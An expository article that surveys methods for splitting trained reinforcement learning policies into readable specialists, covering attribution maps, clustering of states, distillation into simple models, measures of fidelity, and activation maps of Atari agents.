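# Decomposing trained reinforcement learning policies into modular specialists

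## What it means to split a trained policy into specialists

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training does not require these weights to form parts that a person could name. Decomposing a trained policy means looking for such parts after training. A researcher groups the situations the agent meets, trains a small, readable policy for each group, and adds a rule that picks among these policies. Ideally, the researcher then checks whether the pieces match anything in the original network.

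Splitting a policy into specialists may help because, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) argue in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, the policy could need a simple function across most of its range and a more complex one in a few places. A single simple model would then fail in those places, while a single complex model would be needlessly hard to read everywhere else. However, different researchers have worked on different steps, and no published study appears to carry out grouping, copying and checking on a single agent. The evidence for one step therefore usually comes from different agents and tasks than the evidence for the next.

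### States, actions and return

In CartPole, a standard practice task, an agent pushes a cart to keep the pole hinged on it from falling. The state describes the situation at one moment, and in CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. The agent can push left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for every time step the pole stays up. A deterministic policy, π(s), gives one action for each state s, while a stochastic policy, π(a|s), gives a probability for each action a in state s.

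A policy can be very short. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, derived a one-line copy of a trained CartPole network. It computes

f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

and pushes left if f is above zero, right otherwise. With the pole leaning 0.05 radians to the right and the other three numbers at zero, f is about −0.07, so the copy pushes right and drives the cart back under the pole. The copy earned the maximum reward of 500 in their tests, as the network did.

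The return is the total reward over time, usually defined as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Experimenters often report the undiscounted total over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. A value function predicts return. V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The difference between two actions' Q-values measures how much the choice between them matters. When the pole is nearly still and upright, either push will do for a moment, but once it has tipped far enough, only one of them can keep it from falling.

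A regime is a set of states that a method groups together because the policy makes decisions in the same way in all of them. A specialist is a sub-policy for one regime, and a router, or gate, is the function that determines which specialist acts in a given state.

### Scoring the inputs

One way to group states is to compare their attribution maps. An attribution map scores how much each input feature or pixel contributed to the policy's output in one state; for images, it is called a saliency map. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have mostly inspected saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents by eye, for one agent and a few states at a time. Clustering relies more heavily on the maps than inspecting them does, since any error in the maps carries over into the groups.

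The score that takes the least computation is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) took the absolute gradient of the chosen action's Q-value with respect to each pixel in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. The network had two channels, each of which estimated part of the return. The important pixels for one channel related to refilling oxygen, and those for the other related to shooting sharks and the places where sharks tend to appear. A gradient can be misleading because it only describes the effect of small changes around a state. Suppose an output equals its input up to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 3, the gradient is zero, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if the input went back to 0.

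Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) handles this case by using a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and gives feature i the score (xᵢ − bᵢ) times that average. In the flat example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is one third, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole change in output. With several features, the scores add up to the output at x minus the output at b. Every score therefore depends on the baseline, which is awkward to choose in reinforcement learning. Zero is the common choice for pixels, but Bekkemoen and Langseth point out in *ASAP* (2023) that no person has a height of zero metres. Their own masking method uses the agent's start state, which in Mountain Car is the car standing still at the bottom of the valley it has to rock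 its way out of.

Masking replaces a feature with its baseline value, wholly or in part, and records how far the output moves. Features often work jointly, though, so the effect of masking one depends on which others are present. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average over all those possibilities:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the n features that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. Suppose there are two features, and the output is 10 when both are known, 4 when only the first is known, and 0 otherwise. The first feature adds 4 if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 7. The other feature adds 0 or 6, so it scores 3. The number of sets doubles with each feature. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, extract 16 features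 from each Atari observation, which gives 65,536 sets. A trained policy also has no output for a state in which only some features are known. Li and colleagues instead use the policy's average output over the states that share the known features, weighting each state by how likely it is under the policy.

### Grouping, copying and routing

Once every state has a map, k-means clustering can sort the maps into groups. It treats each map as a point with one coordinate per feature. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres. It then assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This lowers the total squared distance between points and their centres. The algorithm produces k groups whether or not the data contain them, so the choice of k needs a separate justification.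 Li and colleagues set k to the number of actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) explains that this choice assumes states with similar Shapley vectors lead to the same action. The same algorithm works on any list of numbers, including raw states and the activations inside a network.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The simplest form for policies is behaviour cloning, which records the teacher's action in each state it encounters and fits the student to those state-action pairs. For discrete actions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the student gives the teacher's action a lower probability. For continuous commands, it is often the squared difference between the student's command and the teacher's. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil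 a World-Model Policy* (2026), the students learned to play robot air hockey from 20,000 recorded episodes containing 713,257 transitions. They received the teacher's actions but not its hidden states. Training only on actions gives a student no particular reason to resemble its teacher internally.

In cloning, a small error by the student can lead to a state the teacher never visited, where the student has no example to follow and errs again. The air hockey researchers applied the standard remedy once. They let each student play, had the teacher label the states the student reached with the actions the teacher would have taken, and added these labeled states to the training data.

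Specialists and a router together make a mixture of experts. In the general form, the action is a weighted sum,

a(s) = w₁(s)·a₁(s) + w₂(s)·a₂(s) + … + w_K(s)·a_K(s),

where aₖ(s) is the action of specialist k and the router supplies the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the router simply selects a specialist. Deproost and colleagues use a selecting router of a very plain kind: it compares the state with a list of stored points, and the linear function attached to the nearest point produces the action. With softer weights several specialists act at once and the regimes blur into one another.

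Many policies are mixtures of experts from the start of training. The policy in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) is one example, and its gait for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, relied on only three of the available experts. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a router whose phases agreed with human labels on 87% of steps. The experts in such systems are real parts of the policy, because the policy is the mixture, even if their meaning still needs study. Splitting a finished network instead creates a separate mixture, and researchers have to show in what respect it corresponds to the original network.

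### Three standards under one word

The specialists can match the original policy in the reward they earn, the actions they take, or how they compute those actions. The literature uses "faithful" for all three, and for other properties too. Bekkemoen and Langseth call their attribution maps faithful because masking the agent's inputs with the maps preserves its return. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "fidelity and faithfulness" refers to how much performance changes after removing the features or states that an explanation marks as critical. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) divides the accuracy of a circuit, a subset of a network's components, by the accuracy of the full model and calls the ratio faithfulness. Three narrower terms avoid this ambiguity.

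Similar return means that the copy collects about as much reward as the teacher. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the copy's actions match the teacher's on a specified set of states. For discrete actions, Qian and colleagues compute it as the share of states in which both choose the same action. For continuous actions, it can be measured by the distance between the two actions. Mechanistic faithfulness is how well the proposed parts match the original network's internal computation. Evidence for it must come from interventions, which deliberately change an input, an activation or a weight to see how the output changes.

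Return can hold up without behavioural fidelity. Qian and colleagues distilled a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks actions by their estimated Q-values, on LunarLander, a task about setting down a small spacecraft. Two of their copies came out like this:

| Copy of the LunarLander DQN | Same action as the teacher | Return, as share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
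| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The logistic regression disagreed with its teacher in more than a quarter of states and earned nearly twice the return, though the teacher, a DQN, was one of the weaker ones and so easier to beat. The tree agreed more often but did far worse, probably because the agreement score counts every state equally, while a few states can decide whether a landing succeeds. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the goal is a good controller, but if the goal is to learn what the teacher does, twice the return is a warning that the copy is a different policy. Li and colleagues, who judge their copies by return alone, found a milder case on Mountain Car, where two of the three copies outperformed the networks they came from.

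Work on distillation outside reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Stanton and colleagues that a student often cannot match its teacher perfectly and need not do so to perform well. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student retaining its teacher's score should not count by default as proof of successful distillation. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple copies of regression networks could match the networks' outputs closely but still lose the predictive gains that justified using the networks.

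Behavioural fidelity can be perfect on the tested states while the inner workings differ. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes 100 clones of one expert, differing only in the random seed used to train them. The task was to drive a taxi through five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, established that 82 of the clones behaved identically. Yet their gradient scores ranked the features differently, with fuel second in some clones and the taxi's horizontal position second in others. When five of these clones had to complete seven jobs instead of five, their probability of success ranged from 0 to 1. Gradient scores are weaker evidence about computation than interventions would be, but the divergence on longer tasks shows that the clones had not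 learned the same function, even though they agreed on every state that five jobs could produce.

Two policies could agree on every possible input and still produce their outputs by different mechanisms. For example, x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) are equal for all x. At x = 3 both give 8, but the first computes 9 as an intermediate value and the second computes 2 and 4. Adding 1 to the 9 changes the result to 9, while adding 1 to the 2 changes it to 12. Intervening on an intermediate value therefore reveals a difference that no comparison of outputs could. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot policies that write out their reasoning, treats consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. In language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a stand-in model can match a model's predictions, or its mechanisms,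 without matching its attributions.

### A steering policy, and four views of how to split one

An invented policy, small enough to work out by hand, gives these ideas something to act on. A vehicle steers towards a goal and away from a hazard. Its state has two features: g, the signed offset of the goal, and c, the closeness of the hazard on a scale from 0 to 1. The steering action is

a = g − 4·max(0, c − 0.5).

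When g = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the hazard term is zero and the action is 0.5. If c rises to 0.9 and g stays the same, the hazard term is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the action is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1.

Researchers hold four views of what makes a split of a trained policy, or of a large network, correct. One is that attribution patterns reveal the regimes, so states belong together when the same features drive the decision. Bekkemoen and Langseth group states this way. Another is that regimes can be found in the agent's behavior and the network's activations, as in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024). A more practical view is that a decomposition is good if its specialists together reproduce the policy. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) and the later method of Deproost and colleagues both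 follow this view. The most demanding view is that a split is correct only if it identifies modules in the network itself, meaning neurons, weights or paths that do an identifiable job and that a researcher can alter with limited effect on the rest.

Researchers disagree about whether attribution maps show which inputs a policy uses. They also disagree about whether a trained policy has separate regimes, and if so how many, and about whether a copy that behaves like the original also computes its actions in a similar way.

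## The view that attribution patterns reveal a policy's regimes

A researcher might group states by the inputs behind each decision because the steering policy can output the same action in response to different inputs. It outputs −1.1 when the goal lies at g = −1.1 and the hazard is far off, at c = 0.2, and also when the goal lies at g = 0.5 and the hazard is close, at c = 0.9. In the first state it is steering for the goal, and in the second it is swerving away from the hazard. A method that groups states by action would put the two together.

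The gradients separate the two regimes. The gradient with respect to (g, c) is (1, 0) in every state below c = 0.5, where the hazard term is zero, and (1, −4) in every state above it. K-means with k = 2 places one centre on each of these values, so every state's gradient matches its centre exactly. A person could name the regimes from the centres, since only the goal matters in the first and the hazard also matters in the second.

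That result is tidy partly because it uses gradients. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) would give the goal a score of g and the hazard a score of −4·max(0, c − 0.5), both of which vary from state to state. If g ranged from −5 to 5, k-means with k = 2 would probably separate states with the goal on one side from states with the goal on the other and miss the hazard.

Bekkemoen and Langseth make the general case for grouping states by attribution. They consider grouping by action circular, because membership in a group of states where an agent accelerates left cannot explain why it accelerates left. Grouping by state value can separate two states that look alike because one is worth more, and people have no feel for state values, so they can't make sense of the difference. Some earlier methods also required a lot of manual work. One clustered a DQN's activations and relied on an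 analyst to interpret the clusters, and another required researchers to write natural-language descriptions of what could be true in each environment. If states are grouped only by what the decisions depend on, the attribution map that a group's members share serves as the group's explanation.

### How ASAP learns groups and maps together

Bekkemoen and Langseth's method, ASAP (attention-based state space abstraction for policy summarization), learns a map for each state and clusters the maps at the same time, instead of computing all the maps first. They run the trained policy, record each state s it visits along with its action probabilities π(·|s), and keep the policy fixed from then on.

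A small neural network reads the state and outputs u, a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. Each is the probability that the state belongs to one of k groups, which Bekkemoen and Langseth call hyperstates. A linear layer followed by a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then turns u into an attention map m with one weight per feature. Finally, the map blends the state with a baseline state b, feature by feature:

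ŝ = m·s + (1 − m)·b

A weight of 1 leaves a feature unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with its baseline value. The map depends on the state only through u, so if every state belongs almost entirely to one hyperstate, there are only k different maps.

Training minimises the following loss, summed over all recorded states:

‖π(·|s) − π(·|ŝ)‖² + λ₁·KL(p‖u) + λ₂·‖m‖₁

The researcher sets λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the second and third terms. Each term rules out a way of producing useless groups.

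The first term is the squared change in the action probabilities when the masked state replaces the real one. Without it, the networks could mask every feature without penalty. In the steering example, the steering command takes the place of the action probabilities, and the baseline is (0, 0). In the state (0.5, 0.2), the map (1, 0) replaces the hazard's closeness with zero, and the command stays at 0.5. In the state (0.5, 0.9), the same map changes the command from −1.1 to 0.5, a squared error of 2.56. A hyperstate containing the second state therefore needs some weight on the hazard.

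The L1 penalty ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the weights in the map. Without it, the map could be all ones, which would reproduce the policy perfectly but show nothing about which features the policy uses. A feature keeps its weight only if masking it would change the action enough to outweigh the penalty.

The KL term sharpens the clusters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far u is from a more decisive target, p. Without this term, a state could stay spread over several hyperstates and have its own private blend of their maps, so there would be no regimes to speak of. For state i and hyperstate j, the target is

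pᵢⱼ = (uᵢⱼ²/hⱼ) / Σₗ(uᵢₗ²/hₗ),

where hⱼ is the total membership of hyperstate j over all states, and the sum runs over all the hyperstates. Suppose a state has memberships of 0.8 and 0.2 in two equally large hyperstates. Squaring gives 0.64 and 0.04, so the target is about 0.94 and 0.06, and training pushes the state towards the first hyperstate. If the first hyperstate is four times as large as the second, the target is 0.8 and 0.2 again, and the push disappears. Dividing by size in this way keeps a single hyperstate from absorbing everything.

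Bekkemoen and Langseth emphasise that the policy influences the clusters only indirectly, through the maps. This is true in that the clustering network never receives the action as an input, but the first term compares action probabilities throughout training, so the clusters adapt to what the policy does. The network also reads the raw state, which probably encourages it to group neighbouring states.

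### From Mountain Car to Flappy Bird

For Mountain Car, Bekkemoen and Langseth used five hyperstates, H0 to H4. The explanation consists of an attention map for each hyperstate, a typical state with the action taken there, and a graph of how often the agent moves between hyperstates. In H0, the policy accelerates left based on velocity alone. In H4, it also accelerates left but gives velocity less weight, so grouping states by action would merge these two hyperstates. Each hyperstate has one transition with a probability of at least 0.92, probably the one back to itself, because the car's state changes little in each time step.

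In H1, both features have zero weight because the policy chooses actions with about the same probabilities as in the baseline state, so masking the features changes nothing. The policy may still use its inputs despite the zero weights.

The explanation for Flappy Bird is richer. The agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by either flapping or doing nothing. It receives 12 features: three for the position of each of the next three pipes, plus the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation. Of the 11 hyperstates, H5 and H6 contain most of the flapping. In H5, the map gives weight to the first pipe, especially its lower edge, and to the second pipe. It includes the bird's rotation but not its velocity, perhaps because a flap changes velocity instantly. In H6, the bird is climbing towards a higher gap in the second pipe, and the policy unexpectedly relies on the first pipe, apparently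 to locate the bird relative to the second. In H8, before any pipe has appeared, the bird's height, velocity and rotation matter more than in any other hyperstate.

These accounts are plausible, but a plausible interpretation of a map is only weak evidence. Bekkemoen and Langseth therefore ran three quantitative tests on five policies they had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks were Mountain Car, CartPole, Flappy Bird, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Swimmer (a simulated robot with continuous actions). For comparison, they also ran k-means on other information from the same policies, including the activations of the last hidden layer and three existing kinds of attribution: estimated Shapley values, feature ablation (a form of masking) and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the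 network.

The first test checked whether states in the same hyperstate resemble one another. It used the silhouette score, which compares a state's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving aside clustering on the states themselves, ASAP scored highest on Mountain Car, at 0.226, and second highest on the other four tasks. All of its scores are low on this scale, so the groups overlap a lot in their raw features.

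The second test replaced the policy with its groups. Each group received a single action, the one the policy favoured on average in that group's states, and the agent then played 100 episodes using only these fixed actions. Bekkemoen and Langseth report these average returns:

| Task | Original policy | ASAP | Activations | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114.4 | −133.1 | −114.4 | −200.0 |
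| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 201.5 | 49.7 |
| Acrobot | −73.1 | −96.5 | −88.6 | −413.0 |
| Flappy Bird | 479.8 | 457.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Swimmer | 305.9 | 337.7 | 309.9 | 309.7 |

ASAP does well in every environment and is the only method compared that keeps the bird in the air. The table is good evidence for ASAP as a procedure, but it does not show that attribution is the right basis for grouping. Shapley values, ablation scores and DeepLIFT scores are attributions too. If attribution patterns as such revealed the regimes, clusters of these scores should have worked as well, but all three failed completely on Mountain Car and none got above 50 on CartPole. ASAP's maps differ in that training adjusted them to preserve the action probabilities. The activations were not adjusted this way and still did better than ASAP on Mountain Car and Acrobot.

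In the third test, the original policy acted on masked states. With ASAP's maps, its return hardly changed on any task. On Flappy Bird, for example, it was 492.3 with masking and 479.8 without, and on Swimmer it was 305.6 with masking and 305.9 without. Masks made from the other attributions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also did little harm on Mountain Car, CartPole and Acrobot. On Flappy Bird, where a slightly mistimed flap can end the game, the best of them scored 13.2. Bekkemoen and Langseth acknowledge that their loss trains ASAP for exactly this test, but add that ASAP has less freedom than its rivals because all the states in a hyperstate must share nearly the same map. A map of ones would pass the test perfectly, so the result is informative only to the extent that the maps remove something.

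The researchers designed ASAP for states with a few meaningful features. Extending it to pixels remains an open problem, as does choosing the number of hyperstates, which they set by hand after several runs.

### An older root in image classification

Researchers were clustering explanations before ASAP. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find out whether image classifiers were right for the wrong reasons. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

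SpRAy starts from heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards layer by layer. Each neuron divides the share it receives, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

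SpRAy then shrinks the heat maps to a common size and applies spectral clustering. This algorithm connects similar maps in a graph and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the connections. If the graph has four nearly separate pieces, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. This jump, called an eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are, which k-means cannot do. The eigengap is not conclusive, though, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which scaled SpRAy up to larger datasets, still treats the number of clusters as a critical choice.

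The best-known result concerns a classifier trained on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. SpRAy found four strategies for the label "horse". The classifier relied on the horse and rider in some images and on hurdles or other riding equipment in others. In the remaining two strategies, one for portrait and one for landscape images, it relied on a source tag printed in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse.

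A second discovery depended more on the clustering. A deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same kind of images sometimes identified aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square. Nobody had noticed this when going through the heat maps by hand, but it was visible in the clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

These are among the strongest results in favour of the view, because in both cases the prediction changed when researchers changed the input that a cluster pointed to. The horse analysis also shows the advantage over grouping by output, since all its images belonged to the same class but the clusters still differed in what the classifier relied on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a simpler case, a digit classifier whose heat maps form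 two clusters, one for images classified by colour and one for those classified by shape.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied agents that play Atari games, but they made their best-known discoveries there by looking at individual heat maps. On Pinball, the maps showed no relevance on the flippers. The agent scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a valuable switch. On Breakout, relevance moved during training from the ball and the paddle to the corners of the field, where the agent had learned to tunnel through the wall of bricks.

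They also applied SpRAy to the game-playing agents, with the overview of strategies for Pinball and Breakout appearing in the article's supplementary figures. This makes SpRAy a direct forerunner of ASAP. However, the screen changes as a game goes on, so clusters of heat maps may partly reflect the course of the game rather than a change in how the agent decides. This is less of a problem for the image results, because the researchers could edit a tag out of a photograph without changing anything else.

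### From Shapley values to readable policies

ASAP and SpRAy produce descriptions, whereas Li and colleagues used attributions to build a new policy, a method that later papers call SILVER. Their Shapley values follow the formulation in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), which argues that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. Calculating these values takes a lot of computation, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proposes a faster approximation.

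Li and colleagues trained three networks per task, using DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C). On CartPole, they sampled states from 100 episodes for each network and computed each state's Shapley vector, which lists the scores of all its features. They used k-means to group the vectors into two clusters, one for each action. They then looked for boundary points, vectors about equally far from both cluster centres, assuming that the policy is undecided there. Because they had stored each state with its vector, they could look up the states these points came from. A linear regression through those states gave the dividing line between the two actions.

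They expect clusters to match actions because the Shapley values in a state add up to the policy's action there minus its average action. Suppose the two actions are coded as −1 and 1, and the average action is 0.2. The values then add up to 0.8 whenever the policy chooses 1 and to −1.2 whenever it chooses −1, so a flat boundary can separate the two sets of vectors. K-means may not find this boundary, because it minimises distances to the cluster centres, and the vectors for a single action may be spread more widely than the gap between the two actions' vectors.

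The same property means that the Shapley vectors already contain the action. Clusters that correspond to actions are close to the grouping that Bekkemoen and Langseth reject as circular. This is not a problem if the aim is to copy the policy, but such clusters cannot distinguish two reasons for the same action, and the main attraction of grouping by attribution was that it could make this distinction.

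The resulting rules are very short. On Mountain Car, with position x and velocity ẋ, the copy of the DQN computes

f = 0.013x − ẋ + 0.0033

and accelerates left if f is above zero, right otherwise. At the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, f is positive when the velocity is below about −0.003. In other words, the rule pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which agrees well with the hyperstate in which ASAP found that velocity alone decided the action, although that was a different network. The rules for PPO and A2C are harder to interpret. In the standard version of the task, the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, and at such speeds both formulas would always accelerate right, so they presumably apply to rescaled inputs.

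On CartPole, the copies of the PPO and A2C networks earned the maximum return in ten test episodes, as the DQN copy did. On Mountain Car, the copies' returns varied less from episode to episode than those of the original networks. Bekkemoen and Langseth's Shapley clusters, by contrast, earned only 49.7 on CartPole, perhaps partly because the two groups calculated Shapley values differently. The groups also used the clusters differently. Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned each cluster one action and used the clusters to control the agent. Li and colleagues used the clusters only to find a few boundary states, then fitted a straight line through those states to determine the actions.

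With more than two actions, the boundaries become ambiguous because a state can lie close to several cluster centres. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* kept the clusters but labelled each boundary state with the action the original policy would take there. The Atari game MsPacman has 9 actions, which gave 9 clusters and 36 pairs of clusters, each with one boundary point. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which gave 153 pairs. That is very little data for fitting a policy with 16 input features. The fitted policies varied in quality. On MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with its PPO teacher in 82.9% of states but played poorly, while on RoadRunner a decision tree agreed with its DQN teacher in only 54.7% of states but earned more reward than the teacher.

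Qian and colleagues then abandoned both the clusters and the boundary points. Their method, ReShap, is a form of behaviour cloning: it fits a decision tree, a logistic regression or a linear regression to all the states the policy visits over 1,000 episodes. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features influence the policy. The copies earned the following shares of their teachers' returns:

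| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The table leaves out the A2C agents on the two Atari games because they took the same action in every state, which any copy can match. Linear regression fails because it treats an action's number as a quantity. If a state is halfway between one with action 2 and one with action 16, it gets action 9, which may be an unrelated move.

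Qian and colleagues also found that, on CartPole, linear rules fitted to all visited states performed about as well as Li and colleagues' rules. The clusters were not necessary for a good copy of the policy, at least on this easy task. A decision tree divides the states into groups to predict actions, so it offers no evidence that attribution patterns reveal regimes.

How much a person learns from these copies depends on the features. On LunarLander, the inputs are physical quantities, and vertical velocity had the largest average Shapley value for all three networks, which makes sense for a task about landing softly. On MsPacman, the 16 features extracted from the screen have no names. The tree copied from the PPO agent first splits on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. One branch covers 76,141 visited states and correctly predicts the agent's action in 99.7% of them, but nobody can say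 what those states have in common on the screen.

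## The view that regimes are found in behaviour and activations

An attribution map describes a single decision, but a strategy can take dozens of steps. In Mountain Car, a car that is moving and accelerating to the right may be on its way to the goal, or it may lack the energy to reach it and soon roll back for a longer run-up. If velocity alone decides the action, the attribution maps for both situations will look alike, and a method such as ASAP will probably group them together. The difference appears only in later steps. Researchers who take this view therefore look for regimes in trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up episodes, or in the activations of a network's hidden layers, which may reflect where the agent is in a longer course of action.

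Rachum, Amitai and Nakar (2026) write in *BXRL* that existing methods can explain a single action, a trajectory or a whole policy, but that the field has lacked a formal definition of a behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes. This view tries to fill that gap.

One difficulty for this view is that many of the policies in this literature have no memory. The network computes each action from the current state, or from the last few frames of a game, so it can't store a strategy from one step to the next. A strategy lasts only if each state the agent reaches leads the network to continue it. The activations could still reflect long-lasting patterns, especially in a DQN, whose last hidden layer has to supply estimates of future reward. Two states that look almost the same can have very different futures. In Seaquest, for example, a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked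 up a diver, and surfacing refills the oxygen if it has but costs a life if it hasn't.

### Maps of three Atari players

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) made an early and influential attempt to find such patterns inside a network. They trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states as the trained networks played. They compressed each list of activations to 50 numbers and applied t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original data stay close together. The map's axes have no meaning, and the distances between far-apart groups mean little.

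The researchers did the rest manually. They wrote code to extract features from each game, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left, and coloured the map by them. They could click on any point to see the screen and its saliency map, and they followed the agent's path from one group of points to another. Where a group had a clear entrance and exit, they interpreted it as an option, a course of action with its own conditions for starting and stopping.

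The Breakout map fits the view best. In three of its clusters, the agent is digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and the clusters differ in the position and direction of the ball. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays in them until it finishes the tunnel. Every path from there to the next clusters, in which the tunnel is open, passes through a single point on the map. Another cluster comes from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. The network assigned the states in this cluster values as high as those of the other tunnel states, which Zahavy and colleagues take as a sign that its representation reflects the dynamics of the game as well as the pixels.

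On Seaquest, the clusters separate mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine has collected a diver. The researchers found a refuelling option that the agent could enter at different oxygen levels but always ended in the same cluster. The map also helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. States with a diver available or on board had no higher estimated value than others, and saliency maps suggested that the agent sometimes treated a diver as an enemy and shot at it.

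On Pacman, the clusters may reflect the course of the game more than the agent's strategy. They correspond to the number of bricks left to eat and to the agent's location. The agent collects the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left and continuing to the top right, and each stage has its own clusters. But any network that registers the disappearing bricks could produce clusters like these. Similarly, three of the Seaquest clusters contain states in which the agent is dying, and they differ in whether the game draws the submarine in black and white, replaces it with drops or removes it. SpRAy's clusters of Atari heat maps may also reflect the course of the game more than the agent's strategy.

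Zahavy and colleagues go further and credit the success of DQNs to hierarchies of this kind, because state clusters allow an agent to learn a different policy for each region. Their evidence does not support such a strong claim, because they observed the clusters without altering any activations and so could not tell whether the network's choices depended on the grouping. They also proposed what would now be called a router with specialists, in which a classifier assigns states to clusters and a separate control rule is learned for each cluster.

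### Putting time into the clustering

The same researchers later replaced much of the manual analysis with a model they called the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, consisting of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In a SAMDP, each state is a cluster of the original states, and each action is a skill that takes the agent from one cluster to another over many steps. This aggregation in space and time produces a graph of clusters and skills small enough for a person to read.

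Ordinary k-means is poorly suited to building this graph because it ignores the order of the states. Suppose three consecutive states have squared distances of 1, 3 and 1 to the centre of cluster A, and of 4, 2 and 4 to the centre of cluster B. K-means assigns the middle state to B, so the agent seems to switch strategy for a single step. One remedy is to assign each state using its neighbours' distances as well as its own. The squared distances over the three steps add up to 5 for A and 10 for B, so the middle state is assigned to A.

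Smoothing over time makes the clusters easier to interpret but weakens them as evidence for this view. The view holds that regimes last for many steps, and an algorithm that smooths over time will find lasting regimes almost regardless of what the network does. To show that regimes persist, a researcher would have to cluster without smoothing and measure how long the agent stays in each cluster.

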